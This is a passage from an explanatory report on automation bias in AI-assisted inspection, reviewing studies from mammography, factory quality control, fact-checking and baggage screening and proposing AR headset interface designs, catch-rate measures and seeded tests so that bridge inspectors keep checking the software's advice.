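When the AI wrongly marked healthy cases, readers' average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues call this a quicker, more superficial review, although readers were right more often in these cases. Correct suggestions did not change how readers fixated. Hall also reports that the readers had little experience with AI, so long-term users might behave differently.

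A later experiment in Gommers's thesis avoided the problem of a fixed order. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI, in an order randomised for each radiologist. In 48 of the cases, the AI had given a cancer a low score or a healthy breast a high one. The radiologists' area under the curve for these cases was only 0.38 without AI, which means they tended to find the healthy breasts more suspicious than the cancers. These cases were therefore hard for the radiologists even without AI. With AI, the figure fell to between 0.21 and 0.23. The researchers recorded the radiologists' eye movements but had not yet analysed them.

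### What carries over to field inspection

These results support the finding from Sandia's letter searches that people cope better with a false mark than with a missing one. They also show that years of experience do not protect people from a detector's misses. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to factory inspection, because at least half the cases in each study showed cancer. The rate among women screened in the Netherlands in 2024 was about 0.7%, and defects in many factories are about as rare.

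Search errors are probably more common on a bridge than on a mammogram, because a mammogram fits on one screen, while a bridge inspector may never go near the far side of a beam. Gaze coverage could therefore be more useful in the field, but it is also harder to measure there. On a screen, a tracker only has to match the gaze to a point on a flat image. A headset relies on its model of the steel and on a snug fit, which may loosen as the inspector climbs.

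### Selecting by gaze

The simplest use of eye tracking is to let inspectors select an object by looking at it. This could help InspectAR's users, whose hand gestures the headset did not always recognise. The HoloLens 2's eye-tracking error makes it impractical to select a single rivet from two metres away, but a designer can make a menu button large enough to select by gaze, which at that distance means 11 cm wide. The button would need to be three times as wide for an inspector who keeps walking.

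*Leveling the Playing Field*, a study of eye tracking in virtual reality, mentions a common worry known as the Midas touch. If looking is enough to select something, people activate things they only meant to look at. For an inspector, a glance at a stain could open a defect report. The usual remedy is to require users to confirm the selection with a pinch, a button press or a spoken word. Kapp and colleagues' measurements show how large the targets need to be, but their participants were looking at a grid of dots rather than carrying out an inspection.

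### Showing unexamined areas

A coverage map divides the headset's 3D model into small patches and shades those the inspector's eyes have not fixated on. It could show that someone has skipped the back of a beam, but it could not reliably show that a walking inspector has skipped one weld, because patches smaller than about 35 cm would often register looks aimed at neighbouring patches.

Someone also has to decide how much coverage is enough. Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists working without AI covered only 11% of the breast, so a map based on their measure would have shaded the other 89% as unexamined. One radiologist covered 18% of the breast and another 7%, but they were almost equally accurate (areas under the curve of 0.95 and 0.96). A useful map for a bridge would probably cover only places where cracks tend to start, such as weld ends and rivet holes.

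Gommers and colleagues measured coverage afterwards and did not show it to the radiologists, so we cannot tell from their study whether a coverage map would help people find more cancers, let alone more cracks. A map also adds graphics to the scene, and shading that stays on throughout the search could hide the steel it marks for the inspector to examine.

### Withholding a cue until the inspector has looked

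Software could hide its marks on a beam until the inspector has looked over all of it. This would preserve the inspector's own search, which the marks might otherwise replace. This safeguard is weaker than asking inspectors to record a decision before they see any advice, because people can look at a beam without judging it.

The Dutch radiologists did something similar when they searched first and then clicked to see the marks. But they chose when to click, and their eye movements did not control what the software showed. They also saw the AI's risk category from the start, so their first search was not fully independent. A test with inspectors would have to compare marks that depend on gaze with marks that appear after a fixed delay, because any benefit might come simply from waiting.

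Withholding marks until the inspector has looked can delay useful ones when the tracker fails. If the tracker does not register a look at one end of the beam, the inspector has to keep staring there to unlock a mark that might have shown them a crack. The system should never delay a hazard warning, such as one about a loose panel overhead, until the inspector has looked.

### Predicting a likely miss

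Dwell time could help software flag defects that an inspector may have seen and dismissed. Radiologists working without AI had looked for more than a second at about 57% of the cancers they missed. The software could prompt an inspector to recheck any spot they looked at for that long but did not report.

But people also take long looks at harmless things. In the factory example, 4,460 unmarked items contain five defects, and an inspector who finds 80% of them misses one. Suppose inspectors take long looks at 57% of the defects they miss and 5% of sound items, without reporting them. The software would prompt about 223 second looks, with a 57% chance that the missed defect is among them. That averages about 390 second looks for each missed defect flagged, compared with nearly 4,500 if the inspector re-examined everything.

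This large saving depends on the assumed figure of 5%, and inspectors may dwell on a far higher share of sound parts. A second look may also lead to the same wrong decision unless it brings new evidence, such as a view from another angle or a colleague's opinion. The mammography researchers used dwell time to classify misses whose locations they already knew, which is much easier than predicting a miss during an inspection.

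### Detecting unchecked acceptance

An inspector who accepts a mark without looking at the marked spot has probably not checked that spot. This is the clearest sign of over-reliance that an eye tracker could detect, and a headset could then prompt the inspector to look before confirming. The mark would have to be large or close enough for the tracker to distinguish looking at it from looking beside it.

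Shorter looks are a much less dependable sign. Taib and colleagues' readers looked more briefly at the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, yet they rejected more of the AI's errors. The difference was 0.02 seconds, less than the 0.033 seconds between two HoloLens 2 samples. A single look by one inspector could not reveal such a change, though an average over thousands of fixations might.

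The closest test in AR is Rejc's juice-mixer experiment, which compared how long people looked at the assistant's chat window and at a separate PDF document. Across the group, people who trusted the assistant more tended to check its answers less, but this pattern cannot show whether a particular person checked a particular answer. The task also was not inspection.

### False readings, gaming and resentment

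Eye-tracking data can overstate or understate what an inspector has looked at. In tests by Chernysh and colleagues, the Quest Pro labelled every sample valid during deliberate eye closures, while its gaze estimate moved by 9.7 degrees. At two metres, that is a shift of 34 cm across the steel, so a coverage map could mark areas as viewed while the inspector's eyes were shut. The headset also stopped recording for up to six seconds at a time, long enough to miss a careful look at a weld. Software should therefore show such gaps as unknown, not as areas the inspector ignored.

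If managers set a target for coverage, inspectors may learn to meet it without looking for cracks. Someone short of time could sweep their eyes over a beam until the shading disappears. Coverage would then rise but no longer measure the search. Requiring longer fixations would make this slower but not impossible. Seeded tests are harder to game because the inspector has to find a defect.

Some inspectors will also resent having their eyes recorded. The recordings could show when they paused or got distracted, and cameras that film the eye can collect data that identifies the wearer. The Apple Vision Pro unlocks by recognising its owner's iris. The radiologists in the mammography studies had less reason to object because they were taking part in research, and five of the 12 in Gommers and colleagues' study were co-authors. Inspectors who feel watched might calibrate the tracker badly or avoid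 wearing the headset.

The law may limit how employers monitor workers. An employer could also reduce this resentment by showing each inspector which areas they have looked at during the job and then deleting the record. But if an inspector missed a crack, the employer could no longer use the record to check whether anyone had looked at the weld.

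## Interface choices that keep inspectors checking

Eye tracking can help show whether an inspector looked at a weld. Designers can influence whether the inspector also forms an independent judgement, because they control when the AI's advice appears and what it contains. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a suggested category already on the screen. The suggestions, which supposedly came from a new AI system, were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

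### Judging before the advice appears

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a bias called anchoring. An inspector who starts from the machine's answer may adjust it instead of weighing the evidence. A display can avoid this by hiding its marks until the inspector has recorded a judgement. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs have the same purpose.

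In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an influential early test with AI, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing them, click a button to get them, or wait 30 seconds for them. The table pools these three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly. Its last row is a rough calculation from the other two rows.

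| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | About 40% | About 72% | About 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy people had lost by seeing its advice. It also seems to have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduces reliance on correct as well as incorrect advice. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a false all-clear on a bridge.

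Experts may respond differently from online workers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results from the start, while others first recorded provisional answers. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers after seeing its results. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Judging first took no extra time. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its results from the start were only slightly more accurate than the others, because they also followed its mistakes.

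One reason for the lack of revisions may be that people defend answers they feel sure of. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch, even after allowing for who was right. An inspector who has confidently cleared a weld may therefore dismiss a defect that the AI correctly marks on it.

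Judging first can also fail because people may move away from a correct answer once they see the AI's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the last of three cases, a simulated AI contradicted the statements. Of the 74 people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment, 49 gave the right answer at first, but only 32 did after seeing it. Of the other 42, 10 ended up fully agreeing with the AI and 32 chose "medium". Among the 76 people who saw the AI's assessment first, 26 gave the right answer. The difference in final accuracy, 43% for those who judged first and 34% for those who saw the assessment first, could be due to chance.

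An inspector might downgrade a reported crack to "monitor" after learning that the software found nothing. Saving the inspector's first judgement would at least leave a record of the change. The display could also show no message when the inspector reports a defect that the software has not marked.

Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. Requiring inspectors to judge first can also remove the main financial reason for buying a headset. If people in Sanei and Moreu's rebar test had needed to judge every spacing first, they would have lost most of the time AR saved them.

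### Advice on request

If the AI's advice appears only when inspectors press a button, they can search without it for as long as they choose. This suits people who want help with only a few difficult items, and it keeps the view clear of graphics until they press it. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, showing advice on request worked about as well as the other forcing designs.

The weakness of showing AI advice only when inspectors press a button is that they have to know when they need help. Someone who has overlooked a crack has no particular reason to press it, and some airport screeners in Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment never switched their aid on. Someone in a hurry can press the button immediately and be anchored by the advice just as if it had appeared automatically. A designer could limit this anchoring by enabling the button only after the inspector has recorded a judgement.

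A compulsory wait is harder to bypass but can slow the work considerably. Factory workers in a Siemens experiment took about five seconds to judge each product, so a 30-second wait before every judgement would make the work take seven times as long. On a bridge, the software may need several seconds to analyse a photograph anyway, and the inspector could examine the weld during that time.

Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study found the forcing designs more complex than immediate explanations. They also tended to like and trust the system less when they had done better on the meals it got wrong. A company that chooses the interface its inspectors prefer could therefore end up with one that encourages over-reliance. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that professionals in high-stakes work may be more willing to accept the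 extra effort. But *Who Does What?* cites findings that forcing can sometimes worsen automation bias or contribute to alert fatigue among doctors.

### A second look after an item has passed

Software can be set to interrupt only when the inspector clears something the software has rated highly suspicious, and then prompt a second look. This is meant to catch misses without replacing the inspector's own search.

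German breast screening has used this design on a large scale. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist had read with AI support. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious region. The radiologist could then accept or reject the alert. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077. These accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts shown.

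After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recalling about the same share of women for further tests. The difference does not show the effect of the alert alone, because the software also labelled many examinations "normal" before anyone read them. Radiologists also chose when to use the software. Two radiologists normally read each examination, so the second might have found some of the 204 cancers without an alert.

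The "normal" label may have counteracted the alert. With the label visible, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations that the software considered normal, compared with 0.23 in the group without AI support. These rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the groups may have differed in other ways, so they only weakly suggest that the label reduced checking. An inspection system could use the alert without the label.

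The median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations with an alert and 30 seconds for those the software left unclassified. Alerts were rare, so the extra time added very little to the average. In the factory example, second looks would be much more frequent. An inspector working alone finds eight of the ten defects and clears about 940 of the 990 sound items. If the software's errors are independent of the inspector's, the software would flag about 96 of the cleared items for a second look, and usually only two of those would be defective.

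The design also does not address items the inspector has wrongly rejected. A second check of rejected parts could be worth adding in a factory that scraps them all. It would be less necessary on a bridge, where a closer test usually follows a reported crack.

### Keeping a reference picture in view

When a picture of what a part should look like is shown beside the object, inspectors don't have to rely on memory. Warden and colleagues' headset experiment suggested that this can make a wrong cue easier to catch.

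*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments. In the first, 48 Siemens factory workers each judged 200 images of electronic products on a computer. All of them had a picture of a faultless product available, as they normally do at work, and saw a quality score from an AI. Half also saw a heatmap, a coloured layer showing where the AI suspected a defect. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists each judged 50 chest X-rays with an AI score, again with or without a heatmap.

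| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmap helped factory workers recognise correct and wrong advice. They found 93% of defects with it and 82% without it, and took about five seconds per image either way. Radiologists with the heatmap followed correct advice more often but rejected wrong advice less often.

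The reference picture may explain part of the contrast. A worker could compare the highlighted component with the same component on a product without faults, while a radiologist has no picture of how the patient's chest would look without disease. But every worker had the picture, so the experiment did not measure its effect. The two tasks also differed in many other ways.

For a bridge, the natural reference is a photograph of the same weld from the last inspection. It has to show the weld from a similar angle, or shadows may look like new damage. If the last inspection missed a crack, an inspector who sees the same faint line in both pictures might conclude that nothing is wrong because nothing has changed. A picture of a known sound weld would help with this problem, but it wouldn't show whether a crack has grown. Any reference picture also takes up part of the view, so it should appear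 only when the inspector is judging a particular spot.

### Marking a place without giving a verdict

A display can outline a suspicious area without labelling it "defective" or giving it a score. The inspector then has to look at the area to decide, whereas they could accept a verdict without looking. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) gives suitable wording for a circuit board example, where the heatmap is a prompt to inspect a section closely rather than simply reject the board. The study measured perceived understanding and trust, so it does not show that this wording improves decisions.

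The best evidence for leaving out the AI's verdict comes from a study of people checking written statements. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online raters judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. A separate AI assistant searched the web for evidence, reasoned about it and reached a verdict. The researchers compared nine versions of its help with no help, using about 72 raters for each. The table covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure and its verdict was right only about 60% of the time.

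| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below no help |
| Opposing arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Evidence without a verdict was the only version that helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and a verdict helped more when the assistant was right but caused over-reliance when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, while a verdict alone had no statistically clear effect. However, a verdict alone can still mislead people. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only an AI's label answered 66% of questions wrongly when the label was wrong, and people without teaching expertise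 answered 76% wrongly. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on these questions.

An outline around a weld is less neutral than a quoted passage because it suggests a defect. It can also lead the inspector to stop searching too early. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) had students look for faults in pictures of chocolate moulds, each containing 81 bars. A simulated AI always indicated whether the mould was faulty, and in half of the experiment it also drew a box around the supposed fault.

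In the second of two experiments, which used small fractures, a correctly placed box cut errors from 33% to 2%. When the AI correctly reported a fault but put the box on the wrong bar, errors rose from 29% to 54%. Eye tracking showed that this was because students looked at the real fault less often, in 54% of trials with a misplaced box compared with 75% when they saw only the verdict. Many found nothing wrong inside the box and concluded that the whole mould was sound.

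The box still reduced total errors because it was usually in the right place. Based on these figures, it would reduce errors on correctly reported faults as long as at least 45% of boxes were on the fault. To reduce the harm from misplaced boxes, the display could apply "nothing wrong here" only to the outlined spot and require a separate judgement before closing the whole item. None of these experiments tested this change.

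A misplaced box raised errors by 10 percentage points in the first chocolate experiment, which let students call up a picture of an intact mould, and by 25 points in the second, which did not offer the picture. This fits the idea that a reference picture protects people from misleading marks, but the first experiment also included easier faults and periods of unaided work, either of which could explain the difference.

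### Reasons and opposing arguments

Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, even though they are meant to expose the mistake behind it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining what it contains. An explanation also usually supports only one answer. If the software mistakes a paint run for a crack, its explanation that the mark is "long, thin and dark" may be accurate but doesn't justify rejecting the weld.

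Whether people examine an explanation depends partly on the effort involved. Checking is worthwhile if:

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the check

If 10% of the advice is wrong, a check reveals 80% of the errors, and each undetected error takes five minutes to repair, then a check saves an average of 24 seconds of repair work (0.1 × 0.8 × 300). It saves time overall only if it takes less than that. An inspector trying to save time would therefore make a ten-second comparison with a reference picture but not a one-minute examination of the whole part. An explanation that shortens the check from a minute to ten seconds makes checking worthwhile, but a long paragraph that takes a minute to read does not, and a vague explanation may reveal no errors at all.

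*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* weighs the effort of checking against its benefits in this way. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This fits the Siemens results, since a worker can quickly see whether a component is missing from the highlighted spot. Highlighting a shadow on a chest X-ray may make the image only slightly easier to judge.

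Showing people opposing arguments is meant to keep a one-sided explanation from persuading them. Jain and colleagues showed some raters two complete arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This avoided the over-reliance that a single argument with a verdict had caused, but it also removed the benefit when the assistant's original verdict was right. The raters may have ignored both arguments. An inspection display might similarly list the features that suggest a crack beside those that suggest a scratch. This would take longer to read and might leave the inspector no better informed, so it makes more sense for a few difficult cases than for every mark.

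Withholding part of the answer is another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations with 264 people who looked for shortest paths through networks and 210 who corrected short texts. *AI Watchdog* reports that partial AI solutions have reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but that complete solutions have reduced it more. Making an explanation harder to use can therefore defeat its purpose, because checking the answer takes more effort.

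The best form of help can also change as people gain experience. When Jain and colleagues ran another round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. On the difficult sentences, evidence alone no longer helped significantly, and showing reasoning, a verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than no help. An organisation that chooses an interface during inspectors' first week should therefore test it again months later.

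### Asking why the inspector agreed

Software often prompts users for a reason only when they reject its advice. This creates a record of disagreements, but it also makes agreeing quicker. Prompting for a reason in both cases would remove that incentive to agree and might make inspectors look at the evidence before accepting a mark or an all-clear.

A system that records only rejections could leave out a lot, as experience in radiology shows. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists using AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. At first they rejected 30% of the positive findings, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started checking less. Recording a reason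 for each acceptance could help managers tell which happened, provided the reason described the image and not just the AI's result.

Acceptances can also hide the most serious errors. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) compared people's decisions with an independent reference on 27 clear cases. People over-relied on the AI in 7.8% of the decisions, each time by agreeing with it when it had missed real disease. If they had been required to give reasons only when they overruled the AI, they would have given none for these errors.

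The evidence that giving reasons prevents such errors is much weaker. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* says earlier work showed that people over-rely less if they have to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. But it appears to cite Buçinca and colleagues, whose forcing designs did not ask people for such a reason.

Time is the main obstacle to asking inspectors for a reason on every item. If each reason takes five seconds, asking for one on all 1,000 items in the factory example would add 83 minutes, while asking only on the 108 marked items and a random 5% of the 892 unmarked ones would add about 13 minutes. Inspectors should choose from observations that another person could check, such as "line ends at paint edge", because "agree with AI" adds no information. They may still learn to select the same observation every time, so designers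 should watch for this and not assume that a completed form shows careful thought.

### Easy correction and a "not analysed" state

An interface can also discourage disagreement by making corrections awkward. Agudo and colleagues modelled their interface on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. People could confirm the AI's assessment with one click, but had to choose another answer from a list to change it. They cite a report that officials using RisCanvi disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the people it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures do not show how many decisions were wrong, and the extra step may not be why officials agree so often. Still, designers can easily avoid that step by giving "accept", "reject" and "unsure" the same number of taps.

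Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that an interface with no friction can give users the impression that checking is unnecessary. The display can make every choice, including correction, equally quick and still require the inspector to look at the spot first. Inspectors should also be able to redraw a loose outline or add a defect the software missed, as InspectAR's users can when they mark out a crack themselves.

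A missing mark is harder to correct, partly because the software may not have analysed the item at all. In the factory example, an unmarked item that the software has analysed has a one in 892 chance of being defective. An item it has not analysed still has the original chance of one in 100, about nine times as high. If both look the same on the display, the inspector cannot tell which one needs more attention.

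People may take the absence of AI markings as a sign that nothing is wrong. In Müller and colleagues' experiments, students cleared fault-free moulds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds faster in the part of the session when the AI could draw boxes, even though it drew none on those moulds. They also made slightly more errors in that part of the session when the AI missed a fault, but the increase could be due to chance.

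The German screening software comes closest to having a separate state for uncertainty. It left about 39% of examinations in the AI group unclassified, neither tagging them "normal" nor treating them as highly suspicious. But it had analysed these images, so "unclassified" did not mean that data was missing. A bridge display would need a separate "not analysed" outline for welds hidden by a pipe or blurred in the photograph. To avoid clutter, the outline could disappear once the inspector has taken a usable photograph or examined the weld by hand. Inspectors might then assume that every weld without an outline is sound, so the display should label other welds "analysed", not "safe".

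### One bridge girder, screen by screen

The sequence below is for an inspector in an AR headset examining the 40 weld ends on one steel girder. It combines several of these choices, and nobody has tested the whole sequence on a bridge.

| Screen | What the inspector sees and does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | A diagram shows the 40 weld ends without any AI marks. Warnings about immediate danger still appear. | Inference |
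| 2. First judgement | The inspector examines each weld end and records "crack", "unsure" or "no crack seen". | Desktop evidence that this reduces agreement with wrong advice (Buçinca and colleagues; Fogliato and colleagues) |
| 3. Gaps | Dashed outlines show weld ends the software could not analyse. The inspector takes another photograph or examines them again by hand. | Inference |
| 4. Second look | An outline appears on any weld end the inspector cleared but the software finds highly suspicious. | Evidence from breast screening (Eisemann and colleagues) |
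| 5. Comparison | A close-up and a photograph from the last inspection appear beside the weld, without a score or verdict. | Indirect evidence from fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) and from picture cues |
| 6. Decision | The inspector chooses the same three answers as before and selects an observation to support the choice. | Inference |
| 7. Record | The system saves the first judgement, the software's result and the final decision separately. | Inference |

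The inspector judges each weld end separately because a single question about the whole girder would be easy to answer without a full search. The "not analysed" outlines appear after this first judgement so that they do not distract the inspector from the other welds. If the inspector reports a crack the software has not marked, no message appears, because Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that contradictory advice can weaken a correct answer.

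Suppose that three of 40 weld ends are cracked. The inspector finds one and clears the other 39. The software could not analyse two of these, including one with a crack, and directs the inspector back to both on screen 3. A new photograph from a better angle shows the crack. On screen 4, the software also outlines four cleared weld ends. Three have runs of paint that also appear in the old photographs, while the fourth has a thin line that was not there at the last inspection. The inspector wipes the line, sees that it remains and changes the answer to "crack".

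If each return visit takes a minute, the two gaps and four second looks add six minutes to the inspection. They would take much longer if the inspector had to move a lift back along the girder, so it would be better to show screens 3 to 6 after every few welds than at the end. The inspector would then learn sooner what the software tends to mark, which might influence later first judgements. A trial would have to compare both versions. Neither would catch a crack that the inspector missed in an area the software analysed but did not mark. That would take another inspector or a different test, such as ultrasound.

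## Work rules, testing and legal duties for inspector oversight

The extra checks in the bridge girder example take at least six minutes. If the contract still pays for an inspection at the old pace, the inspector must make up the time by hurrying the first search or tapping through the later screens. Interface design cannot prevent this, because the designer does not set the schedule.

### Time, authority and feedback

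In the factory example, examining all 892 unmarked items at 20 seconds each takes about five hours. If a production target leaves only two hours, the inspector can examine 40% of them. An inspector who recognises 80% of the defects they examine will then catch 32% of those the machine missed, and one who recognises every defect they examine will catch 40%.

Inspectors also need the authority to act on what they find. If an inspector needs a supervisor's signature to reject a part the machine has cleared, but not to accept it, that rule discourages disagreement just as an awkward menu does. Without feedback, inspectors cannot learn when to distrust the machine.

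*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists workload, training, accountability and the social environment among the causes of automation bias. The employer controls most of these, while the software company controls the interface and instructions.

### A measurable standard

Oversight is effective if the inspector catches a known share of the machine's errors while working at the normal pace:

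Catch rate = machine errors the inspector corrects ÷ machine errors the inspector encounters

An organisation needs to measure how often inspectors catch the machine's misses separately from how often they catch its false alarms, because people usually find false alarms easier to catch. It also needs to know how often inspectors overrule the machine when it is right, since an inspector who rejected every item would catch every miss. Inspectors may catch a much higher share of errors in an unhurried test than on a busy shift.

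The organisation can work out the catch rate it needs from the share of defects it is willing to miss. If the inspector accepts every correct mark, then:

Defects missed overall = defects the machine misses × (1 − catch rate)

If a machine misses 10% of defects, the inspector has to catch 70% of those to keep the overall miss rate to 3%. In Taib and colleagues' study, British mammogram readers found a median of 39% of the cancers their AI had missed. At that rate, 6.1% of the factory's defects would go undetected.

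### False threats in real baggage

Airports already run seeded tests on their baggage screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains the method. The system stores X-ray images of real guns, knives and bombs. It merges one into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, adjusting colour and brightness for the material and density of whatever overlaps the threat. The screener then judges the combined image as part of the normal queue.

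The system records whether the screener reported the threat and gives frequent feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. Managers use each screener's hit rate to identify poor performance. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to take remedial training and pass a test before they resume work.

Some projected threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images containing projected threats. The screeners judged that 24% had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images. The share was 65% when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected the threat into a bag.

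Unrealistic images can make screeners seem better at detecting threats than they are. The airport's average hit rate was 88%, but if screeners caught every unrealistic threat, their hit rate on the realistic ones would be only 82%. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of a fake image instead of signs of a bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the method serves its purpose, since screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic, but they recommend reducing the flaws.

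A hit rate also does not count false alarms, and it measures how well screeners find threats rather than how well they catch the software's errors. To measure how well they catch errors, testers must insert a threat and hide the software's mark on it, or put a false mark on something harmless.

Testing inspectors with false marks is easy, because the headset's software can draw a box on a sound weld. It is harder to test whether they notice a defect the software has missed, since nobody can cut a crack into a bridge that is in use. An organisation could instead hide the mark on a crack it already plans to repair, or attach a cracked specimen like those on the Purdue test bridge. Someone other than the inspector has to keep a list of the tests and make sure that a real crack gets repaired even if the inspector misses it.

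Seeding also makes defects more common, which tends to make people better at finding them. The example machine misses about 20 defects in 20,000 items. Adding 100 seeded misses would make defects six times as common among unmarked items, so inspectors might catch a larger share of them than they normally would.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

A catch rate based on a few errors is mostly guesswork. For a margin of error with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is:

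Number of errors = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

p is the expected catch rate and m is the margin. For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 96 errors.

| What the organisation wants to know | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| A catch rate near 50%, to within 10 points | About 100 |
| A catch rate near 50%, to within 5 points | About 385 |
| A catch rate near 90%, to within 5 points | About 140 |
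| Whether a catch rate has fallen from 50% to 40% | About 390 before and 390 after, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall |

At two seeded errors a week, one inspector would take almost a year to encounter 100. Ten inspectors would take five weeks between them, but each would have faced only ten errors. About one in six inspectors with a true catch rate of 50% would catch three or fewer of those ten by chance. A short test is therefore useful for judging a team or an interface but is a poor basis for disciplining an individual. The formula also understates the uncertainty in the team's figure if some inspectors are much better than others.

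Relying on the machine's natural errors would take far longer. In the factory example, collecting 100 misses would take about 100,000 items, and someone would have to re-examine every unmarked item to find them.

### Inspections that ignore the score

Seeded tests contain only the errors that someone thought to include. Inspecting random items regardless of their risk score can also reveal errors that nobody expected.

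*Risk Management Software and Customs Enforcement in Pakistan* (Best, Dobermann and Hayat, 2026) describes a registered trial that uses this method to compare the customs service's current risk software with a possible replacement. The trial randomly selects import declarations from the red, yellow and green channels, across the whole range of scores, and sends them for a full document check and physical inspection, a procedure called "forced red". Officers do not see the original risk rating, so it cannot influence what they look for.

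The plan was to send about 8,400 declarations through forced red between late January and the end of March 2026. These inspections can show how many problems each program would have let through. The registry entry, last updated in February 2026, contains no results.

A second part of the trial tests whether the new software also helps officers, beyond ranking risks. In it, 48 randomly chosen officers see the software's channel assignments and its predictions about wrong product codes, origins and values, while another 48 work without them. This could bias the first part's results, because the trial measures risk by the gap between the declared value and the value an officer assesses. If officers who see the software's prediction tend to agree with it, the software will look more accurate than it is. Inspections by officers without access should therefore give the fairer comparison.

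Random inspection finds few missed defects when errors are rare. In the factory, a random 5% of unmarked items would include a missed defect only about once in every 20,000 items produced. Seeded tests estimate the inspector's catch rate more quickly there, and random inspections can show whether the seeded errors resemble the real ones.

### Unaided work, training and rotation

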